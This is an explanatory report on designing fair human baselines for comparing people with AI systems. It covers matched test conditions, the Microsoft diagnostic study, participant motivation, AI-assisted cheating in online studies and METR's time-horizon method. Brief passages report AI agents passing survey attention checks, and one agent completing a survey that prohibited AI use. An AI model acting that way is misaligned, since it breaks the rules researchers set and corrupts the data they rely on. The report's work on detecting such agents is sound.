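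Sometimes a difference survives all these adjustments. In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained nine classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was still at chance after a million. Firestone found that eyesight didn't explain the gap, that both sides had the same two answers to choose from, and that nobody had tailored the shapes to people. He concluded that these classifiers lacked the ability, though this is weak evidence about systems with a different design.

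### Cowley and colleagues' principles, and a demonstration

Cowley and colleagues have a more practical aim than Firestone, which is to produce human scores that researchers can fairly set beside an algorithm's. They offer three principles:

- Design the study with the differences and similarities between human and algorithm cognition in mind.
- Match the trials and their expected difficulty.
- Follow good practice in psychology, which includes running pilots, randomising the order of trials, obtaining ethical review and asking participants how they found the task.

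They demonstrated these principles with a test of one-shot learning. Participants saw five classes of object with five examples of each, then a single example from a new class. They then assigned each of six more objects to one of the six classes. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, because people would have recognised real objects from experience. The classes had letters instead of names, so that language didn't help. Because people forget pictures while a computer stores them exactly, participants could see a blurred reminder of each class as they answered.

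The analysis covered 134 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid about $15 an hour. The team picked 200 trials, of which 45% were easy, 45% were hard, and 10% were attention checks, and collected 50 responses to each trial. The algorithm used a network trained on photographs to turn each image into a list of numbers, then chose a label by finding the most similar stored examples.

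| Accuracy | Easy, five examples | Easy, one example | Hard, five examples | Hard, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6% | 95.8% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Algorithm | 92.7% | 54.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

With five examples, the algorithm roughly matched people on easy trials and beat them by about 8 points on hard ones. With one example, it fell far behind, while people did about as well as before. A single overall score would not have shown these differences.

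The paper attributes the algorithm's drop to its poor handling of class imbalance, which arose because it had five stored examples of each familiar class and only one of the new class. An algorithm that corrected for this might have done much better, so the result doesn't show that machines in general are bad at one-shot learning.

The blurred reminders, one for each class including the new one, may also have helped people more than the team intended. Anyone who only compared the test object with the six reminders would have done equally well on new and familiar classes, which is the pattern in the table. The researchers told participants not to do this but acknowledge that some may have. Testing a few people without the reminders would have shown how much they helped.

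### Items and instructions

People and AI systems should normally answer the same questions. If participants can't get through all of them, the team should compare scores only on the questions both sides answered, since otherwise the side with the easier set has an advantage. During the pilot, the team should score the AI system on both the full set and the shared subset. A large difference between the two scores means the subset isn't representative.

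Identical questions still favour the AI system if it saw the answers in training, and they favour people who know the material from elsewhere. A team can look for this in a pilot by adding a few newly written questions and checking whether either side does noticeably worse on them than on the original ones.

The side whose instructions explain more clearly how to earn points has an advantage. If people know that wrong answers carry no penalty, while the AI system is prompted to answer only when certain, people will guess more often and score extra points. During the pilot, the team can ask participants to explain the task in their own words and check the system's wrong answers for signs that the prompt was unclear.

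### Examples, practice and the nested-grammar dispute

Participants in psychology experiments usually get a few practice trials, while researchers often test language models "zero-shot", meaning without examples. This difference favours people, and in one case it seems to have reversed the result.

In the sentence "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the verb "loves" has to agree with "girl", even though the plural "fathers" is closer. The sentence is translated from one of the Italian test sentences in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes, 2021) tested four Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sentences of this kind. The models were nearly perfect when the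 inner noun and verb were close together. Adding three words between them pushed accuracy below chance, so the models picked the wrong verb form more often than the right one. The paper presented this as a shortcoming in how Transformers process sentence structure.

Millière and Rathkopf recount a 2023 study by Lampinen, who noticed that people in research on nested sentences had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen gave language models a prompt containing a few examples to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

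A few examples in a prompt only roughly match a human training session. But if such a small change can eliminate the human lead, the earlier comparison can't show that the models lacked the ability.

It is usually fairest to give people and AI systems the same worked examples, taken from outside the test. The team can measure how much the examples matter by piloting the same model with none, three and ten of them. It can also check whether people's scores rise over the first few trials, which would mean that they were still learning the task when the test began.

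### Tools and reference works

Unequal access to tools favours the side that has them. People are at a disadvantage without reference works, as in the bar exam dispute, and a model without a calculator may fail at a calculation that people can do with pen and paper.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over whether a test was comparable for people and language models. Webb and colleagues found that the models could match or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet and found that the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting along the alphabet, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool for running code. People have to keep count too, but they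 can look back at the rearranged alphabet as they go.

The team can test such an explanation in a pilot by running the system with and without the tool. It can also record what human participants look up, or would have looked up if allowed. If pilot participants with a textbook do no better than those without, the team can leave textbooks out.

### Time, computing power and attempts

A tight time limit usually favours the AI system, which can answer in seconds. The equivalent for the system is a limit on its computing budget. Many current models generate long intermediate text before they answer, and researchers can cap its length. A low cap favours people, since Muennighoff and colleagues, cited by Millière and Rathkopf, found that a higher cap improved scores on difficult maths and science questions.

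An hour of human work has no fixed equivalent in computing. Researchers can raise each side's budget during the pilot until its scores stop improving, then use those budgets in the main study. Or they can match the budgets on something the reader cares about, such as cost or a deadline. On long tasks, they can also use the time people take as the outcome measure.

Extra attempts are a large and easily overlooked advantage. Suppose an AI system has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. If it gets five independent attempts and earns the point when any of them is right, its expected score is

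1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 0.92

or 92%. Real attempts at the same question tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the comparison would still be unfair to biologists who had one attempt. It is more defensible to let the system pool its attempts into one final answer without access to the answer key, since a user could do the same. Even then, the natural human counterpart is a group of biologists who agree on an answer. Running the system repeatedly in the pilot and comparing its single-attempt average with its pooled score shows how much the extra attempts add.

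Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing budget that a team uses to draw out a system's best performance. Poor elicitation favours people, and the result may not last, because someone else can get a much higher score from the same model a week later. Refining the prompt on the test questions favours the AI system, like letting people practise on the exam paper. Teams can guard against this by keeping some questions hidden until the prompt is final.

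### Interface, feedback and fatigue

Most comparisons use on-screen text, which suits language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only simulations make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf". Small or blurry images also disadvantage some participants, and Cowley and colleagues recommend asking people what equipment they are using. Watching a few pilot participants work will reveal most of these problems.

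The interface can lower AI systems' scores too. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared demanding and less demanding ways to test the same ability. For grammar, the demanding method was to ask a model which of two sentences was more correct, and the less demanding method was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to them. Models generally scored lower with the demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A team testing a small model therefore has more reason to worry about answer format than one testing a leading model. The team can try two formats in a pilot and see whether the scores differ.

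Hu and Frank note that a less demanding test isn't necessarily an easier one. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while word problems add a reading task that a team interested only in arithmetic would want to remove.

Feedback after each question may help people improve during the test. Researchers often give an AI system each question in a separate session, so it can't learn from feedback on earlier ones. Fatigue affects only people. Randomising the order of questions spreads the effects of fatigue evenly across questions but doesn't remove them.

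The team can detect learning or fatigue by comparing pilot participants' accuracy early and late in the session. Accuracy can stay steady even when both occur, because their effects can cancel out. Giving feedback to a random half of the pilot group would separate the two. But if the claim is about long, tiring work, such as checking thousands of scans, fatigue is part of what the study should measure.

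### Microsoft's diagnostic study

A Microsoft comparison of AI and physicians shows how one headline result can reflect several of these choices. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The physician or AI system started with two or three sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper had the full case file and released each finding only on request.

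The AI systems included language models given a plain prompt and a system called MAI-DxO, which directs a model to play a panel of five doctors. One doctor tracks the most likely diagnoses, while another looks for evidence against the leading one. The human participants were 21 physicians from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists.

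| Diagnostician | Accuracy | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO's rate was more than four times that of experienced physicians.

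The team matched some conditions well. Physicians used the same Gatekeeper as the AI systems, could order as many tests as they liked, had no time limit and weren't told whether their diagnoses were correct. In a pilot, the team found that the Gatekeeper's reply of "Not Available" to requests for tests that weren't in the published case hinted that the person was on the wrong track. The team then changed the Gatekeeper so that it invented a plausible result instead.

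Physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had kept hidden until their methods were final, while the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set.

Fatigue may have had some effect. Each physician completed 36 cases on average at about 12 minutes each, or roughly seven hours of work. There was no time limit, but the team had asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

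#### The missing textbooks and colleagues

The most controversial condition barred physicians from using outside resources, including search engines, language models and other online sources. Nori and colleagues wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability. They explain that the published cases are accessible online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and that some search engines show AI-written summaries. King and Nori say that physicians also worked without colleagues or textbooks, "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance".

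Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, reply that textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues are central to modern medical practice. They add that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnostic ability, that the journal's cases are deliberately unusual, and that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

The best of the 21 physicians reached 41%, below GPT-4o with a plain prompt, so recruiting more generalists would be unlikely to close the gap. The choice of generalists is a stronger objection than the small sample, because in practice generalists would refer many of these patients to a specialist, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

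It is unclear how much difference the missing resources made. In *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis*, 13 neurologists scored 46% when they relied on their own knowledge and 71% at a later stage, when they could consult outside sources. They also had more clinical information at the later stage, so the 25-point gain can't be attributed to the resources alone. If Microsoft's physicians had gained as much, they would have reached about 45%, still far below MAI-DxO. This is only a rough estimate, since the cases and the physicians were different.

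The team could have dealt with the risk of cheating less drastically, for instance by letting physicians consult an offline medical reference work, where they could not have found the published case.

### Matching the conditions to the claim

Firestone argues that making conditions equal is sometimes "impossible or undesirable". When psychologists compare how different species learn from rewards, they give rats water, children stickers and adults money. Giving all three money would make the conditions identical, but the study would be useless because money doesn't motivate rats.

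Whether people and AI systems should be tested under the same conditions depends on what the researchers want to claim. If the claim is about competence, they should remove obstacles for both, even if the conditions then differ. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion suggests that an obstacle must lower the score and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Small print lowers a biologist's score but has nothing to do with biology, so the team should enlarge it. Not knowing what an enzyme does also lowers the score, but it doesn't count as an obstacle because that knowledge is part of biology. Counting along a rearranged alphabet is harder to classify, which is why researchers disagree about it.

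If the claim is about performance at work, the AI system should have the tools and prompts its users would give it, and people should have their usual resources. These conditions may be very unequal, but that inequality is part of what the study compares. In their persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested claims about both unequal and more closely matched conditions. They let AI systems work at their own speed in some conversations and held them to roughly the debaters' pace and message length in others.

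Microsoft's headline combines the two by comparing physicians without their usual resources to an AI system with elaborate supports, including several simulated panels whose answers it pooled. For a claim about unaided ability, o3 with a plain prompt is a better match, and its score of 78.6% is still nearly four times the physicians'. A claim about medical practice would call for physicians who could consult reference works, colleagues and specialists, but the study included no such group. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the AI system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

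Adjusting test conditions to suit people and AI systems is risky, because someone who dislikes a result can always claim that another obstacle made the test unfair. Researchers can limit this risk by deciding before the study which adjustments they will make and why, and by reporting any mismatch that remains.

A team that can't decide which conditions are fair can also test more than one. It could randomly assign half of the biologists to work from memory and let the other half use textbooks and a web browser. If the groups scored 40% and 48%, the AI system's 80% would beat both, so the team would reach the same conclusion under either condition.

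## Keeping participants motivated and free of AI help

A well-matched test still produces a poor baseline if participants don't try, or if they let a chatbot answer for them. Low effort reduces the human score and exaggerates the AI system's lead, while copying from a good chatbot raises the score and hides part of that lead. Both can happen in the same study, so the average may look plausible because the two errors partly cancel out.

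### Pay, bonuses and session length

Suppose the 100 invented biology questions are multiple choice with four options, and a fifth of the biologists answer at random. These biologists average 25%, so the group's mean falls from 40% to 37%. If the questions require written answers, these biologists score zero and the mean falls to 32%.

Fair pay gives people less reason to rush. Amazon Mechanical Turk pays per task, so a participant's hourly rate depends on how fast they work. Cowley and colleagues timed pilot participants and set the payment per task using a low estimate of how many tasks someone could finish in an hour. That way, careful participants could still earn the intended hourly rate.

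Researchers sometimes blame bots for poor-quality responses that careless people gave. In 2022, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the questionnaire responses in their sample came from humans, and attributed the rest to bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, later papers dispute this and conclude that most poor-quality responses come from people.

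Flat pay rewards people for finishing, whether or not their answers are right, so a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to think. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), about 500 people on Prolific earned the equivalent of $12 an hour, and those who answered correctly entered a draw for two $100 gift cards. If half of them qualified, each place in the draw was worth about 80 cents. Paying a few cents for every correct answer would be a more direct incentive.

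A bonus can make participants try harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, so it will probably help more on a puzzle that takes patience than on a question about an unfamiliar enzyme. A team can test this in a pilot by offering the bonus to a random half of the participants. If both halves score about the same, the bonus isn't worth its cost.

Shorter sessions reduce fatigue, but splitting a four-hour test into four sessions gives people three breaks in which they could drop out or look up answers. Cowley and colleagues limited the number of trials and mixed easy ones with hard ones to keep participants from becoming discouraged. They also suggest removing trials that people may find too difficult or frustrating, though a team's claim then no longer covers the hardest material.

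### Attention checks and exclusion rules

An attention check is an instruction any careful reader can follow, such as selecting "disagree" on a particular line. Easy items with known answers also show whether someone has understood the task, because they resemble the real questions.

Even attentive people sometimes fail attention checks. Suppose a test has five checks, each with four options, and an attentive person passes each one 95% of the time. Requiring a perfect record keeps only 77% (0.95⁵) of attentive participants. Allowing one mistake keeps 98% of them and still excludes 98% of people who click at random.

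Fixing the exclusion rules in advance matters most in a close contest. Suppose ten biologists score 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 45, 50, 55 and 70%. Their mean is 40%. After seeing the results, the team decides that the bottom two weren't trying and removes them:

(400 − 10 − 20) / 8 = 46.25%

This makes little difference if the AI system scored 80%, but if it scored 45%, this turns the system's five-point win into a narrow loss. The bottom two may have been careless, or they may have been conscientious biologists who knew little about the topic. If they had failed attention checks under a rule written beforehand, the team would have had good grounds to remove them. It should still report the mean with and without them.

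A minimum completion time is another rule that doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about AI use by online workers and discarded responses completed in under two minutes, when the median completion time was almost 14 minutes. This rule catches people who rush, but it may miss those who use AI, for reasons discussed below.

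*The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a preliminary study, then inviting only the participants who gave high-quality responses to take part in the main study. Most exclusions then happen before the main study begins. For a baseline, the preliminary study should select for care and honesty, since selecting for high scores would change the population the baseline describes.

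### When people quit the hardest tasks

Attrition is the loss of participants during a study. It biases a baseline when the people who leave would have done worse than those who stay.

Suppose 100 people start a difficult task that 40 of them would solve if they all kept going. Thirty of the 60 who would fail give up and submit nothing. The team receives 70 answers, 40 of them correct, and reports a success rate of 57% instead of 40%.

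Counting every unfinished attempt as a failure gives the right answer here, because everyone who quit was stuck. But someone who left to collect a child from school might have succeeded. If all 30 people who left would have solved the task, the rate would be 70%. The team should ask people why they left, because otherwise it can say only that the rate is between 40% and 70%. It should likewise count an AI system's run as unfinished if it exhausts its computing budget.

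Paying only for complete submissions keeps people from leaving, but it encourages those who have lost interest to click through the remaining questions. Placing some attention checks near the end helps catch them. Randomising the question order also keeps the same questions from always losing the most answers.

### How common AI help is

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used language models to summarise text. Xu and Malkin (2026), who report this range in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, note that the task wasn't typical of survey research. The estimate is now three years old, and it shows what can happen when a task is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, as summarising is.

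Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted text as many times as there were written questions. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The researchers couldn't confirm that the flagged people had used AI, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Cowley and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk before ChatGPT existed, and a team recruiting the same way today might get very different data.

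The flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, however, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers cited unusually fast completion as a sign.

The most direct evidence on how often online participants use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly to their 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

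That 1% may be too low, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers didn't have their histories from those services. It may also understate AI use in human baselines. The average covers more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, and AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, as baselines on difficult tasks often are. In about half of the assisted submissions, workers used AI for help with knowledge or reasoning, which many baselines test.

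The effect on a baseline depends on how much participants copy and how good the AI is:

observed human mean = H + c × (A − H)

Here H is the mean score people would have achieved unaided, A is the score of the AI they copy from, and c is the share of answers they copy. In the table, H is 40% for biologists and A is 80%, both invented, and c is assumed to equal each reported rate.

| Share of answers copied | Observed human mean | AI system's lead |
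|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40 points |
| 1% (Sehgal and colleagues, Prolific) | 40.4% | 39.6 points |
| 8% (Xu and Malkin, Prolific) | 43.2% | 36.8 points |
| 84% (Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk) | 73.6% | 6.4 points |

These effects are probably overstated, because people who use AI don't necessarily use it throughout. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 40% of assisted submissions contained only one exchange with ChatGPT. AI use at the rates found on Prolific wouldn't change the conclusion of this invented study, though it could change the result of a comparison in which people and the AI system scored about the same.

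#### Automated respondents

An AI agent can also complete a whole study by itself. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard quality checks, including logic puzzles. Attention checks designed to catch bored humans therefore do little to stop a capable agent.

Studies disagree about how many AI agents take part in online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that supply survey participants. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific funded the study and created its detection tool. *Estimating the threat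 of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

The two studies used different tests, and inattentive people may have caused some of the online failures. Both studies found large differences between suppliers, so the choice of supplier matters.

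Agents are also becoming cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey that had paid human participants £0.75. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer, so their only running cost was electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. A team with a multiple-choice test could therefore ask participants to explain a few of their answers in their own words.

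### Preventing AI use

The easiest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites Prolific's claim that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted responses by more than 60%. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Prolific, the share of flagged participants fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could have been due to chance. The request also deterred some AI agents. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts once the instructions prohibited AI, although Perplexity's agent completed it in 7 of 30.

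Blocking copy and paste had mixed results. Xu and Malkin tested it on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. In addition, 29% gave useless responses, such as answering "yes" to an open-ended question. Blocking paste also doesn't stop someone from reading a multiple-choice answer off their phone.

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about uplift studies suggested stronger measures, most of which a baseline team can adopt:

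- **Monitoring.** The team checks for AI use and removes people who break the rules. If weaker biologists are more likely to cheat, removing them raises the average, just as dropping the two lowest scorers did. The team should report how many people it removed.
- **Amnesty periods.** After the study, participants can admit to using AI without penalty, and the team excludes their data. This depends on people being honest. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants admitted using AI, even though the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.
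- **Restricted laptops and site blocking.** The team supplies Chromebooks, which are simple laptops, with limited functions, or blocks AI websites on its network. Neither stops someone from using their own phone, so these measures work best in a supervised room.
- **Separated groups.** Staggered sessions, or recruitment from different places, prevent people with AI access from passing on what they learn to people without it. A baseline study may have no group with AI, but separation still helps to stop early participants from sharing questions and answers with later ones.

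For participants at home, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. It invades participants' privacy, and a determined cheat can get around it with a second device. Xu and Malkin also recommend that crowdsourcing platforms offer locked-down browsers like those used for online exams.

#### Bonuses also reward cheating

Paskov and colleagues point out that incentives meant to imitate real-world motivation can also encourage people in the control group to cheat. If biologists get £1 for each correct answer, an honest participant who gets 40 right earns £40, while one who gets 80 right by copying the AI system earns £80. Under flat pay, cheating would save time but earn nothing extra. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, higher rewards were associated with more AI use, though the researchers didn't test whether the rewards caused it.

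Workers who get caught using AI are also unlikely to lose pay. Among the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified as using AI despite an explicit ban, the researchers running the studies had made a payment decision on 60, and they had approved all of them.

Large bonuses therefore make most sense when participants are supervised in person. For an unsupervised online study, fair flat pay with a small bonus is safer, even if some participants try less hard. Several of the practitioners recommended rewarding compliance as well as performance. For example, a team could pay extra for a complete screen recording that shows no AI use, whatever the participant's score.

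### "Internet allowed, AI forbidden"

Many baselines aim to show what people can do with ordinary online resources but without AI. Excluding AI was easier when using it meant visiting a chatbot's website. Now a biologist who types a question into a search engine may see an AI-written answer above the links. She may honestly report that she didn't use AI because she never opened a chatbot, but the answer can still affect her score.

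Blocking chatbot websites doesn't stop participants from seeing AI answers on search pages. Telling them to ignore these answers does little, since they may have read one before they realise what it is. The meaning of "AI" also shifts as tools become familiar. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues mentioned technology that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI".

The rule should therefore name the tools and features it prohibits, including AI summaries in search results. The team can provide a search tool without those summaries, or allow only approved websites and reference works. Both options make the test less like normal work, and participants may still find AI-written text on ordinary web pages. If the claim is about how people work today, the team could allow normal search, including AI summaries. It should then describe the result as the performance of people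 using current search engines, because the baseline is no longer free of AI help.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Some people would rather turn down a study than work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks autonomously, described how this affected its experiments on software developers. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first experiment, in early 2025, METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer.

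A new round began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR found recruitment harder because more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. METR thinks developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI, though its pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably contributed.

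One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and another that takes 2 hours either way. Together they take 22 hours without AI and 4 with it. If the developer submits only the second task, AI will appear to save no time in the study.

METR's raw results now suggest that AI saves returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and new ones 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are the ones AI would help most. It also says only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias.

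METR was measuring uplift, but anyone running a human baseline for programming would have to recruit from the same pool of developers. The effect of refusals on that baseline is harder to predict. If the developers who refuse are out of practice at working unaided, those who remain will be better at it than the typical developer, and the baseline will be too high. It will be too low if the most skilled developers refuse.

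METR is considering giving everyone a fixed set of tasks, which would stop developers from choosing tasks that suit them but wouldn't bring back the people who refuse to take part. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade some of them. A baseline team can ask everyone who declines how often they use AI and how experienced they are, then compare their answers with those of the participants. If the two groups differ widely, the team should report that the baseline describes developers who are still willing to work without AI.

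## Measuring how long people take on long tasks

Each biologist in the invented test either gets a question right or doesn't. On a day-long programming project, though, most skilled people would eventually succeed, so their success rate depends largely on how much time the researchers allow. Evaluations of AI agents therefore often record both whether skilled people succeed and how long they take.

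Time also puts very different tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which METR still uses. Kwa, West and colleagues point out that leading models quickly reach the top of any single benchmark, which makes it hard to compare an old model with a much better one. The time a task takes people has no such ceiling in principle. Their tasks range from picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes about three seconds, to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes about eight hours.

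METR uses these times to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours, because agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed.

### How METR times people

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another 66 were single steps lasting under a minute, such as choosing which file to open, and seven came from a research engineering test called RE-Bench.

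For HCAST, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tried to match tasks to each person's skills.

The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It paid them for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

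METR's own employees did the shortest tasks in a custom web app, because the usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds. For a two-second decision, that added time would be longer than the decision itself.

Altogether, METR collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. On HCAST, 286 of roughly 460 attempts succeeded, or 62%. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times.

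METR had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so it estimated one for each. The estimates came partly from trial runs that staff had done to check the tasks, and partly from the times for similar tasks. The other 76 HCAST tasks averaged fewer than four successful attempts each.

### From human times to a time horizon

METR runs each agent about eight times on every task and fits this formula to the results:

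p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. When a task's human time equals the agent's horizon, the part inside the brackets is zero, so p is σ(0), or 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The formula gives it an 80% chance of succeeding on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. That is fairly typical of the models in the paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

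Under this formula, if every task in the suite really took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double, but the rate of growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Errors that affect long tasks more than short ones would also change the growth rate.

Kwa and colleagues are likewise more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. They estimated that o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

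### Counting people who give up

Suppose five people try a task. Three succeed, in 2, 4 and 16 hours, and two give up after 20 hours. The estimated length of the task depends heavily on how the team summarises these results.

| Summary | Calculation | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | (2 × 4 × 16)^(1/3) | 5.0 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of successes | (2 + 4 + 16) / 3 | 7.3 hours |
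| Median of all five, with failures counted as longer than 20 hours | Middle value of 2, 4, 16, >20, >20 | 16 hours |

To calculate the median, we only need to assume that the two people who gave up would have taken more than 20 hours, not guess exactly how long. If three of the five had given up, the median would be unknown. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for times that researchers only partly observe, can still give an estimate then, but only with further assumptions.

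METR prefers the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because this average predicts model performance better than the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean and the median of a log-normal distribution are the same, so the gap between 5 and 16 hours in the example comes mainly from leaving out the failures, not from the choice of average.

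Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving them out. It would be impractical to collect enough attempts on every task to work out how success depends on time. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise in the subject. METR's pay scheme added to the problem, because contractors could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to an easier task.

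Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the contractors themselves and got a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. One might have expected about eight, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues call the figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, but they also acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. This bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

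Time limits can make it worse. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. With that limit, the person who needed 16 hours in the example would have counted as a failure. Only the times of 2 and 4 hours would remain, and their geometric mean is 2.8 hours.

As with other participants who drop out, how to count the two who gave up at 20 hours depends on why they stopped. If they were bored, 5.0 hours might be a reasonable estimate. If they were stuck on the same bug, the task is much harder than that estimate implies, and 16 hours is closer.

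Two later analyses show roughly how much these choices matter in METR's data. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) said that using the arithmetic mean would increase task lengths by about 25% on average, and that counting failures would increase them too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Failed attempts therefore matter much less for estimating how fast AI agents are improving than for judging whether a particular model can do a day's work.

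### Long tasks that nobody timed

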